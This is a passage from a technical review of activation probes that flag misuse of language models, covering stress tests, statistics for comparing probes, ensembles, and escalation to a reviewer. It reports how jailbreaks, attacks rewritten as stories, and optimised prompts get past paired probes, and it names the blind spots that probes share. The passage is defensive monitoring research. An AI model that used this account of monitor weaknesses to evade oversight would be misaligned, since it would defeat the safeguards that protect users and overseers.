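Label-reversing pairs take more work to write. The matched requests in *The Entanglement Wall* separated probes that had agreed on nearly all familiar prompts. Schwarz first reviewed the paper's main set without seeing which request in each pair was harmful or how the probes had scored.

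Any split of the data should also keep paired versions of a prompt together. *PRISM* includes an audit of a published probe for whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The released code assigned the two versions of each prompt to the training or test set independently, so 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their other version in the training data. A probe can then score well by matching test prompts to near-copies from training.

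### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe still works after developers train a new model from the old one. It used four base models and their distilled successors, which had been trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model. The study is also a useful test of prompts designed to defeat keyword detection.

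Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The same alarming words occur in both classes, as in a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of at most 0.728, while the base-model probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

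Tsatsos then applied the probes to OR-Bench, which contains prompts that sound harmful but are benign, along with truly toxic ones. This table shows the results on the base models:

| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
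| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came specifically from prompts that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, almost as good as the Llama probe. Passing one test designed to defeat keyword matching evidently does not guarantee passing another by different authors.

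The thresholds did not transfer to OR-Bench either. When Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Part of this loss may have occurred because the probes had trained on all of XSTest. A probe usually gives more extreme scores to prompts it has trained on, which would make a threshold set on those prompts too strict for new ones.

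Moving probes from a base model to its distilled successor changed their AUROC on OR-Bench by −0.015 to +0.042. Before the move, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign but alarming prompts, and afterwards they flagged between 38% and 68%. The probe that reached 68% had flagged at most 42% before, so its classification changed on at least 26% of these prompts. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

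### Holding out a whole attack family

A developer can imitate a novel attack by withholding a known family of attacks from training. Withholding a single dataset may not be enough. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, average recall on the two was 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when both were withheld, because training on one had helped the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, withholding the whole family lowered the results by only about one point.

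To measure disagreement, the developer would withhold one family and use only the others to train the full grid of probes and to choose layers, thresholds and the equally accurate set. The developer would then test the probes on the withheld family, and repeat the process for each of the other families. Jailbreaks often wrap an ordinary harmful request in a story or role, so the developer would also check that the same request does not appear in both the training data and the withheld family.

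This is still an imperfect imitation because the language model may have seen public attacks during training, and none of these attacks was written to evade the probes.

### Disputed labels and biased choices

Some apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes a harmful prompt from a harmful interaction. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi is a harmful prompt, but the interaction is safe if the model refuses. A probe trained to detect harmful prompts and one trained to detect harmful interactions could therefore disagree about the request without either making a mistake.

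Rewriting a prompt can also change its label. Kramár and colleagues had a language model turn attacks into stories, which could have made some of them harmless, so they used an automatic check that the model's response to each story was harmful. They still suspect labelling errors in their data. Wrong labels do not affect the disagreement rate, which is calculated without labels, but they can make the better probe look worse. One solution is to have two people label each prompt and to report separately the prompts they label differently.

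Choosing and evaluating a probe on the same test makes the result too optimistic. Suppose 50 probes each have a true recall of 60% and miss attacks independently. On a test of 200 attacks, the best score will be about 68% by chance. A developer can avoid this by using some attack families to choose the probe and others to evaluate it.

A test can also be unfair to one probe. In a theoretical analysis of simple neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues chose the small input change that would most increase one network's error. That network's error rose about threefold, while a network that differed only in its random weights was hardly affected. Attacks that testers develop against the deployed probe could similarly make every alternative look better than it is. Testers should either spend the same effort attacking each candidate or write the attacks without access to any of the probes.

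### How many prompts a comparison needs

If two probes disagree on 7 of 70 prompts, the disagreement rate is 10%, but its 95% interval is roughly

$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{70}}\approx0.10\pm0.07$$

With 70 prompts, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%. Even if the probes agree on all 70, it could be as high as 4%. The interval narrows to about four points either way with 200 prompts and about two with 1,000.

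These figures assume independent prompts. If 200 prompts consist of ten variants of each of 20 templates, and verdicts on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the test is about as informative as 36 independent prompts. The bootstrap used to compute intervals should therefore resample whole templates or pairs, not single prompts.

Small tests also exaggerate the spread between probes, since each measured score contains more noise. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten classifiers for eye disease on images from a new type of camera. The classifiers' AUROC varied more on those 287 images than on the 3,712 ordinary ones, which could have been due to the smaller sample. After estimating the noise in both sets, they found that noise probably did not explain the whole difference (p = 0.007).

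When two probes have different recalls on the same attacks, McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be luck. It ignores the attacks that both catch or both miss. Let $b$ be the number that only the first probe catches and $c$ the number that only the second catches. If the probes are equally good, each of these attacks is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the two-sided p-value is

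$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose the first probe catches 130 of 200 attacks and the second catches 118. The conclusion depends on how much their catches overlap:

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes catch the attack | 114 | 80 |
| Only the first catches it | 16 | 50 |
| Only the second catches it | 4 | 38 |
| Neither catches it | 66 | 32 |
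| Disagreement rate | 10% | 44% |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The first probe is probably better if the overlap is large, but if the overlap is small, the same 12-attack gap could easily be luck, even though the probes disagree more than four times as often. McNemar's test therefore cannot show that two probes agree. If each caught 40 attacks that the other missed, the test would find no difference in how many they catch, but the developer's choice of probe would change the verdict on 80 attacks.

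The same test works for false alarms. The false-positive rates that Kramár and colleagues report for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contains 61 conversations. The early AlphaEvolve probe flagged 1.64% of them, or one conversation, and the short-window attention probe flagged 11.48%, or seven. The p-value is 0.03 if the attention probe also flagged the conversation that the AlphaEvolve probe did, and 0.07 if it did not. The published rates don't show whether it did, so researchers should release each probe's verdict on each conversation.

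Testing fifty probes in pairs takes 1,225 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about 61 of them could show a difference even if all the probes were equally good. Shuffling the misses among all the probes, as described earlier, replaces these comparisons with a single test.

The number of attack families matters as well as the number of prompts. David and Fomin point out that with nine datasets, the smallest two-sided p-value their paired test could produce was 0.004. With five families, the minimum would be 0.06, so even if one probe outperformed another on all five, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

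### Does one stress test predict another?

D'Amour and colleagues found little sign that models that do well on one stress test also do well on others, so a single test may not be enough to separate the probes. They fine-tuned the five BERT models, again 20 times each, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 resulting versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary data, and the researchers compared their rankings on 12 stress tests. Two spelling-error tests with different kinds of text had a correlation of 0.8. But HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences no longer reveal the answer, had correlations of only −0.1 to 0.2 with the other tests. For the image classifiers, none of the correlations between different kinds of degraded photograph was clearly different from zero.

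The size of the spread on each test also differed between ResNet and BiT. Pixelation separated the ResNet copies far more than changed contrast did, but changed contrast separated the BiT copies more than pixelation did. A developer who dropped the contrast test after seeing the ResNet results would have missed the largest spread among the BiT copies.

There is less evidence on activation probes, but it supports the same conclusion. The two typo tests had opposite effects on the multilayer probe, and the ranking of two Gemini probes reversed between jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories. These comparisons cover only a few probe designs, and nobody seems to have measured the correlations across a large set of equally accurate misuse probes.

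A developer with a set of equally accurate probes can calculate how closely different tests agree in ranking them. If two tests rank the probes almost identically, one of them adds little, and it would be more useful to test a different kind of attack. Tests with low correlations are all worth keeping, since a probe's good result on one is weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

The withheld families also give a rough idea of how much disagreement a new family will cause. Suppose a developer has measured disagreement on eight families. If these were a random sample of all attack families, including future ones, the next family would have a one in nine chance of causing more disagreement than any of the eight. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers will look for methods that existing tests do not cover.

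## Combining probes and using their disagreement

When equally accurate probes miss different attacks, a developer can use several together. Probes take so little compute that a service can run five on the same activations. It can then average their scores, take a majority vote, flag an input if any probe flags it, or send inputs they disagree on to a stronger reviewer. How much each method helps depends mostly on whether the probes make the same mistakes.

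### Five probes with 60% recall

Suppose each of five probes catches 60% of novel attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, all five miss an attack with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so flagging a request when any probe flags it catches 99% of attacks. All five pass a harmless request with probability $0.99^5$, so the false-positive rate rises to 4.9%. If their errors are identical, the rates stay at 60% and 1%.

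| Rule | Recall and false positives, independent errors | Recall and false positives, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 60%, 1% | 60%, 1% |
| Flag if any probe flags | 99%, 4.9% | 60%, 1% |
| Flag if at least three flag | 68%, 0.001% | 60%, 1% |
| Send disputed inputs to a perfect reviewer | 99%, almost 0% | 60%, 1% |

The strong result in the last row assumes a reviewer who is never wrong and has a lot of time. If the probes' errors were independent, they would disagree on 91% of the attacks and 4.9% of the harmless requests, or about 49,000 reviews for every million requests. The reviewer would never see an attack if the errors were identical, because the probes would never disagree.

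Averaging is missing from the table because its results depend on the probes' scores, not just their verdicts. Suppose each probe's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2.58 for attacks. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false positives and 60% recall. Averaging five scores with independent errors keeps the means the same but reduces the standard deviation to 0.45. At the same threshold, recall rises only to 71%, while false positives fall almost to zero.

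### Why the thresholds must be reset

Comparing the 99% recall from flagging on any alarm with a single probe's 60% is unfair, because flagging on any alarm raises nearly five times as many false alarms. In the normal-distribution example, lowering a single probe's threshold until it also flags 4.9% of harmless requests raises its recall to 82%. A single probe can therefore provide 22 of the 39 points of apparent gain.

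The fair comparison gives every system the same false-positive rate. To bring the any-alarm rule back to 1%, each probe may flag only 0.2% of harmless requests. Under a majority vote, each may flag 10.6%, because three probes rarely raise the same false alarm by chance. The results look very different after this adjustment:

| Rule | Recall at the original thresholds | Recall with false positives reset to 1% |
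|---|---|---|
| One probe | 60% | 60% |
| Flag if any probe flags | 99% | 91% |
| Flag if at least three flag | 68% | 99% |
| Average the scores | 71% | over 99.9% |

The any-alarm rule goes from the best of the three combinations to the worst. Averaging does best here because the probes all carry the same signal and differ only in their noise. The gain shrinks quickly as the noise becomes correlated. At a 1% false positive rate, the average catches 84% of attacks when the correlation between the probes' scores within each class is 0.5, and 64% when it is 0.9.

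The order reverses for an attack that only one probe can detect. Suppose that probe's scores for the attack centre on 5 and the other four probes' scores centre on 0. With the reset thresholds, the any-alarm rule catches the attack 98% of the time, the average 46%, and the majority vote 6%. Averaging is the better choice for protection against random noise, but a developer whose probes specialise in different attacks has a reason to let a single probe trigger the alarm.

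### Why unanimity is weak evidence

If five independent probes all pass a request, that is strong evidence that it is harmless, but probes usually share training data and so learn the same shortcuts. Suppose that all five rely on alarming words, and that 30% of novel attacks contain none. Every probe misses those and catches 86% of the rest, which gives each the same 60% recall as before. But the share of attacks that all five miss rises from 1% to 30%, so flagging a request when any probe raises an alarm can't bring recall above 70%. Adding fifty more probes of the same kind would not change this, and their agreement would show only that the training procedure produces consistent results.

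For two detectors that see the same prompts, the cost of shared errors has an exact formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the share of attacks that get past both as

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. When both miss rates are 40%, this is $0.16+0.24\rho$. The misses of any two probes in the alarming-words example have a correlation of 0.64, so the pair misses 31% of attacks, nearly twice the 16% that independence would predict.

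Unlike correlated misses, correlated false alarms make it more useful to combine two probes. If both probes flag the same harmless requests, running both flags no more of them than running one. The ideal partner for a probe therefore makes the same false alarms but misses different attacks, so a developer should measure the correlation between false alarms separately from the correlation between misses.

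### Tests on harmful requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured these overlaps for seven safeguards, two of which were linear probes on Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training. One probe read layer 8 and the other layer 16, and both had thresholds set for 1% false positives on ordinary instructions. They blocked 21% and 89% of plain harmful requests, so they were not equally accurate.

The pair was almost useless against prompts that an automated search had optimised to get past safeguards. Of 800 such prompts, the layer-16 probe blocked 30 and the layer-8 probe blocked none, so flagging a prompt when either probe fired caught only the same 30. When the search attacked both probes at once, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 73% against the layer-16 probe alone and 74% with no safeguard. The predicted rate for the pair, calculated by intersecting the results of separate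 attacks on each probe, was 67%. The differences between the first three figures are within the noise, but the prediction was clearly too low. Because both probes failed on the same prompts, adding a second probe of the same type could not fix the problem.

Attacks can succeed against two probes on the same requests because some requests are easier than others to get answered, rather than because the probes share a weakness. When the study's search attacked each probe separately, its successes against the two had a correlation of 0.65 across harmful requests. Differences in request difficulty had already produced a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the search against the undefended model. A developer should compare probes on identical prompts and include a run with no probe.

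False alarms also add up. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of a set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. Run separately, they refused 60% of the prompts between them. That figure would have been 81% if their refusals were independent, so the refusals overlapped considerably. The additional refusals in the combined system apparently came from two safeguards that alter the prompt or the system instructions. Several probes that only read activations would not interact in this way.

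The most encouraging result on misuse comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who combined one probe with a classifier instead of combining several probes. The probe read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and the classifier was a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed training data for the classifiers. The researchers took a weighted average of the two scores and made the comparison fair, in the sense described above, by setting every system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

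Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with another external classifier, about a third of its size, helped only modestly. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other, even though all three were trained on data from the same distribution. The less similar partner therefore helped more, which fits the arithmetic of combining classifiers.

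Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' measured performance, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The rank correlation is computed over all the scores, so it doesn't measure how many attacks both missed. The experiment also doesn't show whether a second probe would have helped as much as the external classifier did.

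### Which component to vary

Much of the optimism about ensembles comes from work on neural networks trained from scratch. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) trained several networks on the same data with different starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. The average was more accurate than a single network and less overconfident on unfamiliar images. Reviewing this research, Banerjee and colleagues write that the method works because different starting weights lead large networks to distinct solutions, and that drawing a new bootstrap sample for each network may add nothing.

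Logistic probes don't meet that condition, because they don't vary with the seed, and even multilayer and attention probes all read the same activations.

Later work also questions what the diversity contributes. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single, larger networks that were equally accurate on familiar data, and found that the larger networks did about as well on unfamiliar data. If the same holds for probes, one better probe would provide some of an ensemble's benefit.

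*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) gives a sense of which kinds of variation matter. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether a second training run on the same data would produce a language model with the same weaknesses. They started with three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, with different pretraining seeds. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models.

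The researchers collected 20 responses from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses:

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run as well | 0.811 |
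| The pretraining run and its data | 0.779 |

Models had noticeably different weaknesses when each went through the whole training process separately, but they were nearly identical when only the last stage was repeated. Using new pretraining data as well added little further difference. This pattern held for all 25 datasets.

Pretraining runs diverged even when they used the same seed, apparently because of tiny numerical differences between runs on graphics processors. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed, the resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the correlation for separate runs than to the correlation for near-copies.

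They also tested the any-alarm rule by treating a pair of models as refusing whenever either one refuses. The test looked at prompts that a model answered at least nine times in ten. Pairing models from separate pretraining runs reduced the share of such prompts 1.28 times as much as pairing near-copies did, whereas the researchers had predicted 1.5 times. The more varied pair did this without measurably changing how many benign prompts were wrongly refused (the difference was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero). Its advantage was still smaller than the correlations might suggest, and two models from separate runs still share most of their weaknesses.

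This experiment varies language models, not probes, and measures refusals instead of detection. But retraining a probe with a new seed resembles repeating the last stage of a model's training, since both reuse the same pretrained model. By analogy, five probes trained on one model with different seeds would be close to copies of each other, while probes on two separately pretrained models might fail more independently. A further experiment in the study supports this idea. For each prompt, the researchers edited a single number in a model's activations, its position along the direction associated with refusal, to match a model from another pretraining run. This moved the edited model's pattern of weaknesses about halfway towards the other model's. Separate runs therefore differ in a signal that a linear probe could plausibly read.

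The disadvantage is the extra compute, because the second language model would have to process every request just to supply its activations. A small second model, such as the external classifier of Cunningham and colleagues, may be a reasonable compromise.

Changing the safety data lowered the correlation even further, to 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run. Most of that drop came from one collection of jailbreaks whose training portion was in the original safety data. On the other collection the correlation was 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for separate runs with the same safety data. This suggests that training probes on prompts from new sources can create more variety than using new seeds, mainly on attacks that resemble the prompts in one of the sources.

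### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Disagreement can be measured without labels, and under one condition it can be used to estimate the error rate on new traffic. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two networks trained with different seeds disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong.

Let $p$ be the share of retrained probes that flag an input. Two probes picked at random disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$. Suppose the shares are calibrated, so that 70% of the inputs flagged by 70% of the probes are harmful. Then the probability that an input is harmless and a randomly chosen probe flags it is $p(1-p)$, and the probability that it is harmful and the probe passes it is also $p(1-p)$. The probe's total error rate is therefore $2p(1-p)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Both are 42% when $p$ is 0.7.

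Shared shortcuts break the calibration condition. If every probe misses an attack, $p$ is zero, and the formula predicts no error. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) reproduced the work and found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows. They also pointed out that checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace.

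Disagreement between classifiers can greatly underestimate their error rate. Gomez and colleagues retrained toxicity classifiers with different seeds. On text written to challenge such classifiers, two seeds disagreed on 8.4% of inputs, while the reference model was wrong on about 42%, so an estimate based on disagreement would have been about a fifth of the actual error rate.

When attacks are rare, disagreement across all traffic mostly estimates false alarms rather than missed attacks, even if the calibration condition holds. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, missing every attack adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate.

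Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose a more robust method in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. For some changes in the data, plotting many models' accuracy on familiar inputs against their accuracy on new inputs gives a straight line, after a standard rescaling. They found that in these cases, plotting the agreement between pairs of models in the same way gives almost the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels on the new data, so a developer can fit the line using agreement and then use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar inputs.

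This corrects for some shared error, because it uses the rate at which agreement falls instead of the raw disagreement. But it assumes the straight line exists, which nobody can confirm for an attack that has not appeared yet. It also needs models of varied accuracy. Equally accurate probes give a cluster of points that many different lines would fit, so a developer would have to add some deliberately weaker probes.

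The later study of this method on CLIP features found that the two lines matched reliably only when the classifiers started from different random weights. Varying just the order or selection of the training data was not enough. This version of the method would therefore fail for logistic probes trained to convergence.

### Training probes to disagree

Instead of hoping that retraining produces different probes, a developer can train them to differ. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) do this in *Agree to Disagree*, with a method called D-BAT. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. If the two models give an unlabelled input probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being harmful, the added penalty is

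$$-\log\left[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models give opposite labels. If the first model's probability is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model also gives 0.9, and 0.20 when it gives 0.1.

The intent and word probes from the start of the topic show how this could help. Suppose normal training produces the word probe, and the unlabelled set contains the printer request and the question about killing a Python process. A second probe could fit the training labels and disagree with the word probe on both requests only by using intent. The developer would get the intent probe without labelling either request.

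*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a related method, DivDis, which trains several classifiers at once on shared features. It rewards them for making statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled data, so that one classifier's answer doesn't help predict another's. The developer then labels a few of these inputs and keeps the classifier that does best on them.

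Both methods assume that the unlabelled data contain inputs for which the misleading cue and the real one point to different labels. Ordinary traffic may contain very few such inputs, and penalizing the probes for agreeing on ordinary recipes would push the second probe to flag those recipes. DivDis also needs some labels from the new data, while D-BAT has no built-in way to tell which of its models learned the right cue.

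*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested these assumptions on images. Both methods were very sensitive to the mixture of unlabelled data, and each worked best on a different mixture. They also depended on the choice of network and its pretraining, and accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower with the second-best choice than with the best. Training a larger number of diverse models did not solve these problems.

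No one appears to have published a test of either method on misuse probes. Such a test would require little compute with stored activations, and the attack families withheld from a stress test could supply the unlabelled data. The developer would have to use different families for training and testing, since otherwise the test attacks would no longer be novel.

### Sending difficult inputs to a reviewer

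Deployed systems already send some inputs to a stronger model, but they usually choose them by a single probe's score. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on this score. Their cascade passes inputs below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model prompted to judge whether the request is a cyberattack.

Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash for review gave a lower test error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But a gain is plausible because the two have different weaknesses. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, while the probe missed 42%, but Flash missed 8.7% of the known jailbreaks and the probe only 2.4%. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse.

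The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe also starts with one probe. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier and then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of monitoring real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. People paid to break the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system without the probe. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none nearly half the time by chance. The attack data therefore don't establish that the new system is more robust, though it costs about an eighth as much to run.

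These cascades have the same blind spot. An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the reviewer, however good the reviewer is. Sending inputs on which several probes disagree would catch some of these, but would overlook others. Suppose three probes flag inputs that score above 0.5, and a cascade based on the first probe reviews its scores between 0.3 and 0.7:

| Scores of the three probes | Review by the first probe's uncertainty | Review by disagreement |
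|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | Yes | No |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | No | No |

Uncertainty catches the borderline case, and disagreement catches the divergent failure. Neither catches the shared failure in the last row. Only a check that does not depend on these probes could catch it, such as reviewing a small random sample of all traffic.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a score that covers both of the first two cases. It measures how far the average prediction is from 0.5, then subtracts how much the individual predictions change when small random noise is added to the input. With $M$ models $f_k$, their average $\bar f$, and $S$ noisy copies $v_j$ of the input $x$, the score is

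$$c(x)=\left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\right|$$

Inputs with low scores go to a reviewer. The first term is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45 for the three rows of the table, so a cutoff of 0.2 would send the first two for review. The second term would also send inputs whose predictions are confident but fragile. For probes, the noise could go directly into the stored activations, which would take almost no compute.

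In tests on language understanding and tabular data, an ensemble used this way left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than a single model did, but required moderately more reviews. These tests didn't involve misuse, and no published study seems to compare disagreement with a single probe's uncertainty on novel attacks for the same number of reviews.

### Making conflicting models agree

Another option is to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents three methods for editing the predictions of models that are almost equally accurate.

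Pairwise reconciliation builds on an observation by Roth and colleagues. If one model's predicted risk exceeds another's by at least 0.2 on every input in a group, then at least one model's average prediction for the group must be off by 0.1 or more from the true rate. Labelled validation data can show which. The method repeatedly picks the pairs of models that disagree most, finds which model in each pair does worse on the disputed validation inputs, and shifts that model's predictions towards the labels and the original average prediction of all the models. It then applies the same shift to new inputs on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.

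Local patching works on one model at a time. For each new input, it finds similar validation inputs and checks whether the model's errors on them are mostly in the same direction. If so, it corrects the prediction by the average of those errors. The last method, outlier correction, finds labelled examples that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts and changes their labels.

Across several datasets, pairwise reconciliation often reduced measured disagreement to nearly zero while accuracy stayed competitive. Haghighat and colleagues note that reconciliation cannot by itself correct a bias that all the models share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement to reconcile.

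Relying on familiar labelled data could do harm when the probes face novel misuse attempts. If one probe often flags validation prompts that another passes, and nearly all of these flags are false alarms, reconciliation would lower the first probe's scores whenever the two disagree in this direction. That correction could then suppress the only correct alarm on a new attack that the other probe misses. Local patching would compare the attack with the most similar familiar examples, which may well be harmless. Outlier correction is the most obviously dangerous, because a correctly labelled attack that every probe misses looks just like a labelling mistake.

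Methods that reconcile disagreeing models suit decisions such as lending, where applicants resemble past applicants and inconsistency is itself unfair. Consistency matters less in misuse monitoring, because the only sign of a new attack may be one probe flagging an input that the others pass. A developer who does reconcile probes should keep each probe's original output and use those outputs to decide what to review.
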